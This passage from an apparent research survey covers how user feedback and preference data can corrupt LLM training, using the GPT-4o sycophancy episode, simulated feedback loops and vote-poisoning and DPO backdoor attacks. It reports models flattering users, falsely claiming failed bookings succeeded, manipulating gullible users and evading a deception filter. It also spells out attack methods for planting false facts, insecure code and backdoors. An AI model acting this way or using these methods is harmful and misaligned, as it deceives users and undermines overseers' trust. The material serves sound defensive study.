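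In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) adapt this approach to DPO. They estimate each rater's reliability from several ratings per pair, infer the most probable label, and give less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree. They treat the inferred label as a statistical summary of differing opinions, which is wise because many questions have no consensus answer. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) gave four motivated computer-science students unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, and the students agreed very little. An attacker can hide false votes among such questions.

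Filtering raters can also change what a model learns when nobody is hostile. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, and the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of who rates each item matters too. In one simulation from *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026), controlling that choice raised the share of answers that a model flagged as unsafe from 15.6% to 72.4%, although every rating was honest.

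### Raters who misreport to gain influence

Trolls want the model to be wrong, but other raters may want the platform to give their opinions more weight or pay them more. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) study such raters on a platform that combines their reports and trains a model on the result with DPO. They prove that reliability estimates of the kind used in latent class analysis reward dishonesty. The estimated truth follows the majority, so a rater who copies the majority looks reliable whatever they believe.

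Checking reports against the truth doesn't automatically solve the problem. Suppose a platform gives a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 to those within 0.5, and nothing to the rest. A rater who thinks an answer has a 60% chance of being right can expect a weight of 0.3 for saying so and 0.6 for claiming 80%. Hao and Duan propose a smoother rule:

new weight = old weight × (1 − s × average squared error)

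The same rater now expects a squared error of 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for claiming certainty, so honest reporting is the better choice. The rule works only if the platform can check the true answer later. Hao and Duan give the examples of traffic jams, which road sensors record, and busy radio channels. On a radio task, training with their rule produced a better model than the alternatives they tried.

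The rule discourages raters who value weight for its own sake, but it does much less to stop someone who builds up weight to give a lie more influence. The step size s depends on the number of raters and rounds. With 50 raters and 500 rounds of 20 questions, s is about 0.08, and one completely false answer reduces a rater's weight by about 0.4%, or not at all if nobody can check the answer.

For questions whose answers can't be checked, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment schemes that can make honest opinions more profitable than dishonest ones. It also notes that training rules that remove the incentive to misreport may produce a worse model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for an idealised case in which raters can misreport which answer they prefer, but not how strongly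 they prefer it. In the limit, these raters gain nothing by lying.

### Why one owner is not enough

Most of these methods compare people with each other. If an assistant has a single user, the second term of the trust score is practically the same for every example, so the score ranks the examples just as the per-example filter would. Latent class analysis needs several people to label the same messages, at least twice as many messages as people, and both kinds of label from each person. Huang and colleagues' weighting formula fails with a single user without producing an error, because it treats a pair with one rater as unanimous.

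Members of a household could check each other's corrections, but they would have to read each other's conversations, a privacy problem that Ilagan also raises for public chatbots. Large platforms also have trouble getting repeated ratings because, as Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators*, they can't require users to repeat an annotation. Cai and Li instead propose showing each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Someone who chooses the weaker model's answer about half the time is probably clicking at random.

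Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each, kept the 80% who seemed most attentive, and trained a model with DPO on their choices. The filter raised the trained model's win rate against the untrained one by one to six percentage points. This method doesn't need a second rater for any pair, so an operator who already knew how often the stronger model should win could try it on a single owner. But it models careless users, not hostile ones, and a person who chooses sensibly 49 times and lies once will look attentive.

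The owner of a small home assistant has an advantage in usually knowing everyone who talks to it. On a public platform, Zhao and colleagues warn, determined attackers can change their internet addresses to escape a bad record. However, Nova's sample training entry omits the sender, and a channel gate treats everyone on an approved channel the same, whatever they have said before.

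## GPT-4o in April 2025: user approval as a misleading training signal

Honest users can also mislead a model if many of them reward the same fault. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. No attacker was involved, but the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and OpenAI suspects that this reward made the problem worse.

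A user may sincerely prefer a flattering answer, but a vote for it is a low-quality label if the answer was wrong or bad for that user. Filters that flag raters who disagree with everyone else will miss such votes if most people like being agreed with.

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, early usage had clearly shown a problem with the model. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a brief explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a longer one on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

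### An extra reward for approval

In the reinforcement learning that OpenAI describes, the model writes answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The reward combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect what the model learns.

Adding user approval to the reward can change which answer scores highest. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64, even though the frank answer still scores higher on the older signals.

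OpenAI believes that something like this happened, but has not given the weights. The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the votes had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

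OpenAI added the vote signal and the resulting model was sycophantic, but how much the votes contributed to the sycophancy is not established. Repeating the training without the vote signal and comparing the two models would test this, but neither post reports such a test. The first post is more direct than the second, stating that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also mentions votes as a normal part of OpenAI's training, so the April update may have changed their weight rather than introduced them.

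### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

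The A/B test was a weak check for flattery because it relied on votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users' approval had pushed the model towards flattery in training, it would also have made the flattering model look better in the test.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a release even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider a trial phase with volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. In its first post, OpenAI had said it would change how it collected feedback and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction might catch advice that people come to regret, but it could miss wrong answers that users never discover are wrong.

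OpenAI did not promise to stop training on user votes. The data and training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes filtered datasets and reinforcement learning but does not mention votes, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still trains on them and, if so, how much weight they get.

### Learning which users to manipulate

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of user approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already studied that effect in a simulation. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had language models play the users and rate its answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained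 the model on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which is related to DPO but learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. They then repeated the process with the retrained model and more simulated users until the ratings stopped rising.

In one scenario, the assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-style chats, users wanted encouragement to drink, gamble or steal, and the assistant learned to give it. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and was also found in Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights.

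In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some had background notes describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these "gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement. The others, whose notes described them as independent, did not. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating the others appropriately.

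It may seem odd that the other 98% didn't prevent this. Suppose that harmful encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by *a* points and lowers anyone else's by *b*, and let *p* be the share of gameable users. If the model can't tell the groups apart, encouraging everyone pays only when

p × a > (1 − p) × b

With *p* at 2%, *a* would have to be more than 49 times *b*. But if the model can tell the two groups apart, it can gain *a* from one without losing *b* from the other, however small *p* is. The honest majority's votes then offer little protection, because they come from conversations in which the model behaves well anyway.

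Training only on the highest and lowest ratings can also magnify a small group's influence. If the top sixteenth is selected from all users' ratings together, and the gameable 2% of users give the highest ratings, that 2% supplies 32% of the thumbs up.

The cue that identifies the group can be arbitrary. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to target users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. When the opening messages gave no clue, the model had to infer the kind of user from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

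Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor that training creates without an attacker, with the user's profile as the trigger. Someone could also use the same kind of votes to change a model deliberately, as in the LLM Hypnosis experiments.

A backdoor of this kind is hard to see in averages. If 2% of users are gameable and a model harms all of them but nobody else, it still behaves well in 98% of conversations, and its average rating goes up. Standard benchmarks may include no prompts from the affected group. Williams and colleagues found that the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model on two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original.

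Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped either. When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They recommend inspecting conversations like those in the training data, which usually only the developer can do.

The experiment shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. All the users were simulated, the booking tool always failed, and in one scenario a harmful choice led to a good experience and therefore to better ratings. Current models are far more capable than the ones in the study, which might make them harder to corrupt but could also make them better at recognising which users are easy to please.

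### Filters and added safety data

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so the model looked safer while continuing to manipulate people in the therapy chats.

The second remedy used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. One version worked like a confidence threshold, rating harm from 1 to 5 and removing any conversation rated above 2. Another kept the harmful conversations and used them as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

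The booking scenario shows how a filter can fail. The filtering model could see the tool's error message, and its instructions explained that hiding errors from the user was deception. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. This still avoided admitting the error, but the filter was less likely to flag it.

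In the therapy chats, by contrast, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Each of these may have been acceptable on its own, but together they rewarded a shift towards harm. A filter that judges one conversation or preference pair at a time can't detect such a pattern.

### Thanks for failed work

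A user's reaction can mislead a model even if the model has no chance to manipulate anyone. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes a very small model, with 0.6 billion weights, that shopped in a simulated store by day and was retrained every night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. A second model selected those attempts by reading the simulated customers' reactions. The small model was trained mainly to imitate accepted attempts. The system used DPO only when a failed attempt led to a successful retry, which gave it a preference pair.

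Some customers were polite even when the assistant failed. One asked for loafers, got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left. The second model gave this reaction the top score with a confidence of 0.92, well above its threshold of 0.65. Three of the five runs learned from one to three such failures on the first night. By the next day their scores had fallen from about 13 out of 100 to between 0 and 3, and they never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, not far below the average of 62 for runs that learned from the true outcomes.

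The one to three examples were nearly all the data those runs had. Failures made up at least 96% of everything the three runs learned from. Across 97 two-week runs in the store, runs with a higher share of failures among their accepted attempts tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp also tried waiting for five accepted attempts before retraining, and two of five runs still collapsed. Nova's minimum of 50 pairs should dilute a single mistake more, but it can't help if the same misreading affects most of the batch.

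A stricter reader helped for a while. It first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict was good. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for its predecessor, but it also recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. Four of the five runs that used it scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, while the fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up. By day 60 the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22. The attempts they learned from were still mostly real successes, but there were too few to sustain what the model had learned.

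Interpreting a user's reaction correctly doesn't reveal failures that the user couldn't see. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the assistant had changed their booking or order. The strict reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant.

Misleading feedback does less damage when another signal remains accurate. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), simulated users gave a score and a written comment on each task. When the comments were made deliberately misleading on 80% of tasks and the scores were left unchanged, the agent still improved from 21.30 to 28.95. But a version that did not use the feedback to guide its grading criteria reached 28.23, so comments of that quality added little.

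### Ordinary chats can still improve a model

Data from users can still be useful. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on complaints instead of votes. They cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, often because they feel strongly, but say dissatisfaction is common in the conversations themselves. In their source data, a language model had classified 12% of 88,920 conversations as dissatisfied and 5% as satisfied.

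DRIFT uses the answer the user disliked as the rejected answer. The model being trained writes the chosen answer after seeing the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to improve. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, and the model writes new chosen answers in the next round. Before the first round, a warm-up trained the model on 491 pairs in which a real revision had satisfied the user.

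On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, the score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 for a model with 7 billion weights and from 55.1 to 58.4 for one with 14 billion. In a longer test, the smaller model's score reached 52.5 after four rounds and slipped to 51.2 after the fifth. The gains look larger on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, but this judge tends to prefer long answers. A corrected score reduces the advantage of length. The table gives the raw and corrected scores for the version of each model with the highest raw win rate.

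| Model | Raw win rate before | Raw win rate after | Length-corrected before | Length-corrected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 37.7% | 46.6% | 39.7% | 42.7% |
| 14 billion weights | 36.7% | 48.8% | 43.6% | 45.4% |

The correction removes about two-thirds of the smaller model's gain and most of the larger model's. On WildBench, these versions' answers were 10% and 23% longer than before. A judge model's scores can therefore overstate an improvement, just as user approval can.

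Wang and colleagues also checked safety. The success rate of attempts to provoke harmful answers was 0.01 both before training and after two rounds, and a toxicity score on a scale from 1 to 5 rose from 1.56 to 1.58. These results are reassuring about general harmfulness but provide little evidence about targeted flattery, which similar tests missed in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

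*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that doesn't use preference pairs. The method resembles the directive signal in OpenClaw-RL, but puts the user's next message into the prompt instead of a hint. If that message is about an unrelated subject, it barely changes the probability the model assigns to its earlier answer, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

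They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations that contained signs of feedback. Its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and it also improved on tests of instruction following, mathematics and coding, creative writing and general knowledge. When they used 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, the AlpacaEval score still rose to 50.7, but the score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4. Ordinary noise did little harm here, but Liu and colleagues found that training on feedback from real chats helped only on an easy benchmark and not on a harder one, so the method seems to matter.

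The main benchmarks in this study don't test safety, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish benign feedback from hostile feedback. The method also learns quickly. After 50 interactions with one simulated user who had a fixed taste in writing style, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. When a simulated user's taste reversed, the model soon followed. A user could therefore teach the model a bad habit quickly, although an operator could also use that speed to correct one.

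These successes are consistent with the GPT-4o episode, because the benchmark gains came from old conversations with other models. The users in those logs never reacted to the model being trained, so its own flattery could not please them and be rewarded. Jin and colleagues, who also trained on fixed data, expect major gains from a continuous loop in which a deployed model learns from reactions to its own answers. In such a loop, the model's flattery could be rewarded.

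## LLM Hypnosis: what one user can teach a model with votes alone

The users who may have made GPT-4o sycophantic were voting for answers they liked. Someone could also vote deliberately to teach a model a particular falsehood, but there are reasons to expect this to fail. An ordinary user can't write the model's answers, and other users' votes should far outweigh one person's. Earlier research also suggested that training on preferences changes a model's tone and caution but not its factual knowledge.

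*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues at MIT and IBM, 2025) tested an attack by a user who could only write prompts and give thumbs up or down. After training on the votes, the model usually preferred the attacker's false claims in multiple-choice questions, even when the questions contained none of the attacker's instructions. However, it rarely produced the claims in its own words, and the effect was much weaker when the model was trained with DPO.

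### How KTO learns from a single vote

Most of the experiments used KTO, the method from Williams and colleagues' simulations that needs no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it because votes on single answers are easier to collect. Let v be +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. The loss for one answer is

loss = 1 − σ(u), where u = v × β × [ log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) − z ]

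The baseline z measures how far the model has drifted overall from the reference model. The software estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts and checking whether those answers have also become more probable. If training made a liked answer more probable in a crude way that also raised z, the loss would hardly fall. The model therefore has to learn something more specific about what made the answer good.

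The training step for one vote is proportional to

β × v × σ(u) × (1 − σ(u)) × ∇log π(answer)

The factor σ(u) × (1 − σ(u)) is 0.25 at the start of training, when u is zero, and shrinks as u moves away from zero. If training has pushed the model so far against a vote that u is −4, the factor is only 0.02, whereas DPO would give a pair with a margin of −4 a weight of 0.98. Ethayarajh and colleagues count this as an advantage of KTO, because an example that conflicts so strongly with the others may be mislabelled, but they warn that KTO can also ignore difficult but correct examples.

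This protection doesn't help on a question that nobody else votes on, because the attacker's votes then have nothing to conflict with.

### Why the model has to waver

The attacker must first get the model to write the false answer. Ordering the model to repeat it would usually work, but an upvote would then teach the model very little, because it was already almost certain to write that answer after that prompt. If the model almost never writes the false answer, the attacker rarely gets a chance to upvote it. Hilel and colleagues therefore used prompts that made the model about equally likely to give a false answer or a harmless one. The attacker upvoted the false answer when it appeared and could downvote the harmless one.

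A simplified calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose the model can give only these two answers and gives the false one with probability p. At the start of KTO training, an upvote for the false answer shifts the model towards it by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and a downvote for the harmless answer shifts it the same way by an amount proportional to p. The false answer appears in a share p of conversations and the harmless one in the rest, so the average shift per conversation is proportional to

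p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 0.5 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 1% or 99%. A model at 50% therefore learns about 25 times as much per conversation as one at 1% or 99%. The attacker can cast a useful vote whichever answer appears.

Large commercial models can also give either answer to such a prompt. In their *LLM Hypnosis* poster for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues report that GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, compared with 47% for Qwen 2.5 and 68% for Zephyr-7B, the small open model used in the training experiments. By the formula above, all three rates give at least 87% of the maximum effect. The GPT-5 result covers only the first half of the attack, because outsiders can't retrain the model on their votes to test the second.

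The second half is less obvious, because the model might learn only how to respond to the attacker's strange prompt. But the same weights produce its answers to every prompt, so making a sentence more probable in one context often makes it more probable in similar ones. The attacker can increase the similarity by including in the prompt the plain question that future users will ask. In the experiments, this raised the success rate from 51% to 65%, which supports the explanation.

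### What the votes changed

For the first tests, Hilel and colleagues invented an animal called a "wag", which lives in the jungles of Africa. They trained Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 examples. Of these, 200 came from the attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. Each test question then paired a false statement about the wag with a harmless alternative, and the attack succeeded if the model assigned the false statement a higher probability.

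| Training data from the attacker | Model prefers the false statement |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Votes on wavering prompts | 51% |
| Votes on wavering prompts that include the plain question | 65% |
| Examples that the attacker wrote directly | 97% |

The last row, in which the attacker has access to the training data, gives a ceiling for what votes might achieve. An attacker limited to votes achieved about two-thirds of that effect. General ability barely changed. On TinyMMLU, a short test of academic subjects, the model scored 63.2% before training, 62.9% after the attack with written examples and about 60% after the attacks with votes.

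The test may somewhat overstate how well the attack works. Some of the false statements used in training and testing appear to come from the same list. If so, the model could sometimes succeed by recognising a sentence from training. The model also had little to unlearn, since the animal doesn't exist.

Hilel and colleagues ran a more realistic test with four made-up financial headlines, including ones reporting a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index and the cancellation of the iPhone 17. Poisoning raised the rate at which the model preferred the fake headline from 34% to about 81%. The high starting rate is a sign of how weak the model was. Zephyr-7B also dates from 2023, so it could not have known what later happened to the iPhone 17. The result is therefore better evidence about claims a model can't check against its own knowledge than about facts it knows well.

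### Diluting the poison

Hilel and colleagues used the same headlines to test whether clean data would stop the attack from working. They combined between 0 and 1,000 poisoned examples with between 0 and 10,000 clean ones. For each combination, they trained the model 60 times per headline, or 240 times in all. With so many runs, a few lucky ones are unlikely to explain the averages.

With 10,000 clean examples alone, the model preferred the fake headline 32% of the time. Adding 100 poisoned examples (a poison rate of 1%), which would take one person an afternoon of voting at most, raised this to 73%.

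It is not certain how many poisoned examples produced that 73%. The first version of the paper suggests there were 1,000. If so, the poison rate was 9%, and extra clean data did weaken the attack somewhat, since the same version gives 85% for 1,000 poisoned examples among 2,000 clean ones. On the poster, however, Hilel and colleagues conclude that clean data do not reduce the effect and may even help the model to generalise what it learned from the poison.

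The clean examples were poorly suited to resisting the attack because they came from UltraFeedback, on which Zephyr-7B had already trained, and had nothing to do with the headlines. A thousand honest votes on recipes and essays don't contradict a claim about share prices. Qu and colleagues' calculation for DPO, in which the balance of labels on each comparison decides the outcome, would predict the same weakness. A better test of whether honest users protect one another would include people who ask about the S&P 500 and vote for accurate answers. The experiment had no such users, so it shows that volume alone is a poor defence, but not that a single user could outvote thousands of others on the same question.

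The test also used at most 10,000 clean examples. If 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had voted once a week, OpenAI would have collected five million votes a week, and 100 poisoned votes would have been 0.002% of one week's total. Those 100 votes might still have an effect if what matters is the number of poisoned votes rather than their share of the total, which other experiments test more directly.

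### Preferring a falsehood and writing it

The multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to a true statement and a false one, without having it write an answer. Suppose the model would write the true statement 0.2% of the time and the false one 0.1%, and training raises the second figure to 0.3%. The test would then count the attack as successful, although a user who asked the question would see the false statement only three times in a thousand.

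The open-ended tests suggest that this difference matters a great deal. When Hilel and colleagues asked the trained model questions and let it answer freely, the invented facts mostly did not appear. They appeared in 16% of answers only when half of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, which would require one user to cast 5,000 votes and everyone else combined to cast hardly any more than that. The poster gives similarly low figures, 11% for the invented animal and 8% for fake news, both with large amounts of training data.

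The training settings may have contributed to the gap. The main runs used a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, of 0.0001. That is twenty times the rate of 0.000005 that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend as a starting point for KTO, and which they found worked best in all their setups for models of about this size. They warn that too high a rate can make both liked and disliked answers less probable. The false statement could then become more probable than the harmless one even as the model became less likely to write either. This explanation is untested. A run at the recommended rate would be an easy way to check it, and would also show how well the attack works under more ordinary training.

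In the insecure-code experiment, the attacker wanted the model to write code that switched off a security check when contacting a sensitive service, such as a cryptocurrency exchange. Without the check, someone on the same network could impersonate the service and intercept the data. The attacker upvoted the insecure version and downvoted the secure one. In the first version of the paper, the model's preference for the insecure code rose from at most 3% to 53%. In the later open-ended test, the insecure code appeared in 60% of answers.

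Code was probably easier to poison because the attack changes one small option in a program the model would have written anyway, whereas to state an invented fact, the model must replace its normal answer with a whole new claim. If so, votes would be better suited to changing a model's habits than to teaching it invented facts. A bad habit in code can do more damage, because users often run code without reading every line. But the poison was also much more concentrated in the first code experiment, where it made up 2,000 of the 5,000 examples (40%), although Hilel and colleagues wrote that a few hundred votes were enough to shift the model's behaviour.

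### The weak result with DPO

DPO requires pairs of responses, but an attacker who can make a model vary its answer can get both by asking twice. The latest version of *LLM Hypnosis* includes a DPO experiment in which the attack reached 11% on multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. Hilel and colleagues call these results comparable to those with KTO. In the ICLR abstract, they conclude more broadly that the vulnerability "is not loss-specific", meaning that it does not depend on the training method.

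The comparison is reasonable only for open-ended answers, where both methods usually gave low figures for invented facts. On multiple choice, DPO's 11% is far below the 51% to 81% that votes achieved with KTO. It is only six points above the untrained model's 5% on questions about the invented animal, and well below that model's 34% on fake headlines. The experiment is at best weak evidence that votes alone can plant a fact through DPO, and no evidence that the large KTO effects would carry over.

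Concluding that DPO is safe would be equally rash, because the formulas give no reason to expect it to be less vulnerable. At the start of training, a DPO pair has a weight of 0.5, while the same two answers as separate KTO votes have a weight of 0.25 each, so the pair pushes the model twice as hard in the same direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues also expect KTO to handle noisy and contradictory feedback better than DPO. The two methods need different settings, and the best learning rate for KTO is usually two to ten times that for DPO, so a single weak result could reflect the settings rather than the method. A convincing comparison would use the same poison and model, and would first tune each method separately on clean data.

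Attackers with more access have succeeded against DPO, as in the case of the backdoor planted with half a percent of the data. It remains uncertain how much an attacker can do against DPO when the model writes both answers.

### What a commercial service might do differently

All the training experiments used one small model, a handful of planted claims and a single kind of insecure code. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that the results may depend on the content they chose, and that commercial providers may already filter out malicious votes. They contacted major providers about the attack but report no replies. No independent replication seems to have appeared, although each training run took less than an hour on one high-end graphics processor.

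A provider could make the attack harder by limiting how many votes from one account enter the training data. The basic version needs many similar prompts from the same person, so the attacker would have to recruit helpers or open more accounts. The provider could also flag votes on answers that repeat a sentence from the prompt, although this would discard some honest feedback from people who had asked for proofreading or quotation. Scoring users by their record, as Ju and colleagues did for BlenderBot, would help less against someone who voted honestly on everything else.

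How a provider uses votes also matters. The experiments trained the model directly on the votes, but reinforcement learning like OpenAI's can only reward answers the model produces. If the model almost never mentions the invented animal when it answers freely, training will rarely reward it for doing so, unless the provider also trains on the attacker's wavering prompts. Insecure code that the model already writes now and then would be easier to reinforce.

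A false correction to Nova is more like the examples the attacker wrote directly than like a vote. Those examples raised the preference for the false claim to 97%. But that result used KTO and 200 poisoned examples, and none of the published results shows what five poisoned pairs could do with DPO in one of Nova's batches of 50, which would have the same poison rate.

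## Flipped labels in DPO: a backdoor from half a percent of the data

An intruder who can edit the training file can choose which pairs to corrupt, and can train their own copy of the model to learn which pairs matter most. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measured how much choosing the pairs helps. The claim that half a percent of the data is enough to plant a backdoor through DPO comes from their experiments, which they first circulated in 2024 and ran on models that are now old.

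### Choosing which pairs to flip

The training data were 42,537 pairs from a public Anthropic collection in which annotators had marked the less harmful of two answers. To poison a pair, Pathmanathan and colleagues added a trigger to the end of the prompt and flipped the label, so that the more harmful answer became the chosen one. They wanted the model to help with any kind of harmful request when the trigger appeared. They trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, each with about 7 billion weights, using DPO with a β of 0.1.

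In some runs, the pairs to flip were chosen at random. In others, they were the pairs with the highest *DPO score*, the margin a pair has in a model trained on the clean data. DPO gives more weight to pairs that contradict what the model has learned, so flipping these pairs should have an unusually strong effect, but only once the model has learned the opposite preference from the unflipped pairs.

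GPT-4 then rated the answers to 200 test prompts on a scale from 1 (the model refuses) to 5 (it complies fully). The table gives the average ratings for Llama 2. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Poison rate | Random pairs, 2 epochs | Selected pairs, 2 epochs | Random pairs, 5 epochs | Selected pairs, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
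| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |

Half a percent of the data is about 212 pairs. After five epochs, they did as much damage as about 1,700 randomly chosen ones, but after two epochs they had done hardly any, so the half-percent claim depends on long training. The effect is also partial, since a rating of 3 means the model engages with a harmful request without precautions, while a rating of 4 means it writes explicitly prohibited content.

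A second measure is less favourable to the claim. A reward model trained on clean data scored each model's answers with and without the trigger, and the difference shows how much worse the trigger made them. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, has the results for all three models. After five epochs they were:

| Model | 0.5% random | 0.5% selected | 1% selected | 4% random |
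|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
| Gemma | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

Poisoning half a percent of the data clearly affected every model when the pairs were selected, but had almost no effect when they were chosen at random. On Mistral and Gemma, however, the selected pairs had only about half the effect of 4% random poison. To roughly match or exceed the effect of 4% random poison on all three models, 1% of the data, or about 425 selected pairs, had to be poisoned. Selection therefore reduced the number of poisoned pairs needed for a similar effect by a factor of about four or more.

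Choosing which pairs to poison may help an attacker less against reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method that first trains a reward model on the pairs and then trains the assistant to earn high rewards. Earlier experiments by Rando and Tramèr needed about 4% poisoned data to plant a backdoor through RLHF, and choosing the pairs with the largest reward differences did not help. Pathmanathan and colleagues found DPO and RLHF about equally vulnerable to random flips. They suspect that RLHF's two stages make it harder to attack efficiently, but they did not test this.

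In tests on Llama 2 with 4% and 5% of the data poisoned, a lower β made the backdoor stronger because it let the model move further from the reference model. More training epochs generally strengthened it too, most visibly at low poison rates. An operator could reduce the risk with a higher β and shorter training, but the model would also learn less from honest corrections.

### Filters that missed the poison, and the attack's limits

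Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several filters that look for unusual training examples. Other researchers had developed most of these filters for image classifiers. One relies on poisoned examples standing apart from clean ones in the model's internal representations, but they didn't in these models. Another, which groups pairs by their gradients, produced a few groups that were mostly poison, but each contained only one to five pairs, so removing them would have made little difference.

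A third filter removes the 10% of pairs with the highest loss, on the theory that wrongly labelled examples are hard to fit. It missed most of the poison. Removing pairs with unusually *low* loss worked better, catching 60% of the poisoned pairs selected by DPO score, presumably because the model had learned the backdoor well enough to fit these pairs easily. That filter still missed most randomly chosen poison, and an operator who didn't know how the attacker had chosen the pairs would have had no reason to prefer it.

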